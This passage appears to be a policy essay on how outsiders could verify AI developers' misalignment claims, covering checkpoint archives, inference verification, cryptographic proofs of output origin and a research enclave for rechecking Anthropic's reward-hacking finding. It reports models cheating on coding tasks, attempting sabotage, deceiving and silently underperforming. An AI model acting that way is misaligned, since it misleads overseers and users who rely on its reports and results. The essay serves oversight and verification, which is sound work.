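Whenever a developer makes an important claim about a model, it could give a frozen copy of the model to a government institute or a national archive. Evaluators could then test that copy even after the developer replaced the model. The copy would be a fixed record, like the trial protocol that outsiders used to check Study 329.

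In a much cheaper version, the developer would deposit only a hash of the weights. Anyone who later had access to the weights could recompute the hash and check whether it matched. Competitors could learn nothing useful from the hash, and the developer could not reassign it to another model, as it could with an arbitrary identifier. But a hash is useless if the developer deletes the weights, so the developer would also have to promise to keep them. Outsiders cannot be sure, for instance, that the model behind the Hugging Face attack will still exist in five years.

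Security is a much stronger objection to a shared archive of model checkpoints than storage. Anyone who wants to steal several companies' best models now has to break into each company, whereas a shared archive would put them all in one place. Storage is a minor obstacle because a hundred checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take about 200 terabytes, though resuming training would require additional data for each one.

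The archive could reduce this risk by splitting the decryption key between itself and the developer, so that a thief would need both parts. But the developer could then block a test by withholding its part. To prevent this, a court could hold a third part, with any two of the three enough to decrypt the model. The developer and the archive could cooperate on routine tests, and the archive could go to court if the developer refused. This is more complicated than a simple deposit, but a developer is unlikely to hand over its most valuable product under a simpler arrangement.

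Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and pass on only what each needs. An archive could do this by running an evaluator's secret tests itself. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to accept the archive as unbiased.

### Proving which model produced an output

Even a deposited checkpoint may not be the model that produced a particular transcript. In February 2026, Anthropic set out possible security projects, since listed in its *Previous goals* (2026). By April it had chosen to work on "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs to trace them to a specific set of weights. It wanted to guard against attackers who might break in and alter a model after training.

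In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that a prototype was running on the systems that serve its customers. The company had also begun signing all its internal model traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless glitch. It now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to provide the same assurance. It has not said how much computation the prototype adds, which models it covers or whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

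*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that auditors would want such a tool to check whether a developer was running the model that outsiders had evaluated or a modified version. The public cannot yet use Anthropic's signatures for this, since only Anthropic can check them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes the more basic objection that a signed receipt comes from the party whose honesty is in doubt. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to examine the system from inside, which would be a useful first step.

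An evaluator with its own copy of the model can check an output by running the same prompt again, but tiny numerical differences can change the answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely next word. It proposes repeating the run with the same random seed, the number that determines how the model chooses among possible words. Most of the output should then match. In tests, the method almost perfectly identified models whose weights had been compressed to four bits each, using only 300 tokens (short pieces of text) of output. It requires nothing extra from the developer, but the evaluator needs the weights, so the method suits an archive or an enclave rather than the public.

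Cryptographic proofs let an evaluator verify that an answer came from a particular model without having its weights. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, then produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights gave the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The largest result that *Sable* (2026) describes for earlier systems took up to 15 minutes per response, for models with up to 13 billion weights.

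Newer methods save time by checking less or by giving a different kind of guarantee. Song, an independent researcher, needed 450 seconds on a graphics processor to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights, and an ordinary processor could check a proof in about 10 milliseconds. But the method tests only a sample of the computation, so at its default settings a developer could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the work would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their method added 0.97% to the developer's computing time on Meta's LLaMA 2, an older open-weight model.

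Speed matters less for misalignment claims than for a commercial service. A developer that published 12 transcripts would have to prove only those 12, which would take three hours at 15 minutes each. Model size is the bigger problem, since none of these results comes from a model as large as those developers now make claims about.

### What a proof of origin leaves out

A genuine transcript can still be misleading. A developer could generate 10,000 answers and publish proofs for the 12 best, so readers would also need to know how it chose them.

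The weights also do not fully determine what users receive. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable said that if a filter detected someone using the model to develop advanced language models, the model would silently perform worse. A proof that covered only the weights would not reveal this. Song's method also covers hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, but its first version leaves out external filters.

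A failed check is also hard to interpret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that a mismatch might come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. The glitch Anthropic found was harmless, but an outsider who saw only a failed signature could not have known that. Developers and evaluators would need to test the system thoroughly beforehand to learn which false alarms are common.

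Most importantly, a proof about an output doesn't show how the model came to behave that way. Two models could give the same deceptive answer, one because training had rewarded deception and the other because someone had deliberately trained it to deceive as a test. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the training records and possibly a new training run.

### What an enclave would need for the reward-hacking finding

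Anthropic reported in 2025 that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Nobody has built a research enclave where outsiders could check this finding. The table uses it as an example to show what such an enclave would have to contain and how each item relates to the different kinds of claim.

| Material | What outsiders could do | Claims it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
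| Test transcripts and scoring code | Count the results again | That the behaviour occurred, and how often |
| Checkpoints from before, during and after training | Repeat the tests and try new ones | How often it occurs, and whether a search missed anything |
| Training environments and their graders | Confirm that models can cheat in them, and train other models there | What caused the misalignment |
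| Training transcripts and scores | See when cheating began and whether training rewarded it | That cheating occurred, and part of the evidence about its cause |
| Training code, settings and synthetic documents | Change one ingredient and train again | What caused the misalignment |
| Computing budget | Pay for new tests and training | Rates and negative findings at modest cost; causes at much greater cost |

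None of this would establish that the overall risk from Anthropic's models is low. That risk also depends on how people use the models and how well the safeguards work, so the enclave would also need monitoring records from real use. The experiment could still disprove part of an argument for low risk, for example if the tests the argument relied on failed to detect a model known to be misaligned.

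### From recounting to retraining

Outsiders could start by checking the transcripts, which would take very little computing power. They would classify a random sample of answers without seeing the original scores, then measure how often they agreed with Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept the random seeds, the outsiders could also use *DiFR*'s approach to check that the transcripts came from the checkpoints in the enclave. This would be a good test for a swapped checkpoint, because a substitute model would be unlikely to reproduce the original's exact words.

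Outsiders could then run new tests on the same checkpoints to check the published rates. If the model attempted sabotage in 48 of 400 trials of the sabotage test, the rate would be 12%, as Anthropic reported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. The outsiders could also check the models trained with inoculation prompting, which appeared much better behaved, for problems that Anthropic's tests had missed.

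Establishing the cause is much harder. Researchers would want to compare training in the original environments, in repaired ones where cheating is impossible, and in the original ones with inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny trained five times with the same recipe and got noticeably different misalignment scores, so one run per condition would not be enough. Three runs per condition would mean nine training runs on a large model.

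An easier and probably more informative first step would be for outsiders to train an open-weight model in Anthropic's environments, using the same synthetic documents and training method. The open replications changed both the model and the environments, and this experiment would help separate their effects. If the model became broadly misaligned in Anthropic's environments but not in the open ones, something about Anthropic's environments would be a likely cause. If it did not, the explanation would more likely lie in the model or its earlier training. The experiment would not require access to Claude's weights, which are Anthropic's most valuable secret.

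Outside researchers could also check the training records without repeating the whole run. Suppose Anthropic had saved 100 checkpoints at regular intervals, and the researchers repeated the training between five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. This would take only about 5% of the original computation. If the records were false for 20 of the intervals, the researchers would have about a two in three chance of choosing at least one of those. Small numerical differences would make it harder to decide whether a repeated stretch matched. The check would help to confirm that the training happened as described, but it would not show which part of the training caused the misalignment.

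All these checks depend on complete records. Anthropic aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, mainly to detect theft, sabotage and tampering. The same records would make it much easier to load files into an enclave and to notice if any are missing.

### What an output checker could release

An output checker could safely release most of the important information, including the number of trials, the misalignment rates, the differences between training runs and the rule for classifying answers. A table of cheating rates for each environment would be riskier if competitors could tell from the environment names which tasks Anthropic trains on. The checker could combine the environments into broad groups, such as tasks with faulty tests and tasks with unprotected answer files.

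The checker would need to read transcripts more carefully. It could release a random selection after removing dangerous instructions and any text copied from a training environment. Random selection would prevent the developer from picking the mildest examples.

The checker would also have to consider whether a researcher was smuggling out secrets. Limiting the size of the output would protect the weights well. If each study could release one megabyte, it would take 2 million studies to copy a 2-terabyte model. The same limit would do little to protect training environments, because the text of a coding task can easily fit in a megabyte. Someone would therefore have to read every output that could contain such text, including the researchers' code.

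If Anthropic employed the checker, the checker's decisions would in effect give the company a right to redact findings. Statistical agencies use their own staff for this work, but those agencies rarely have a stake in the findings. A public body would be a better employer when the research concerns a developer's models. It could hear appeals from researchers and publish how many results it had refused to release, with a general reason for each refusal.
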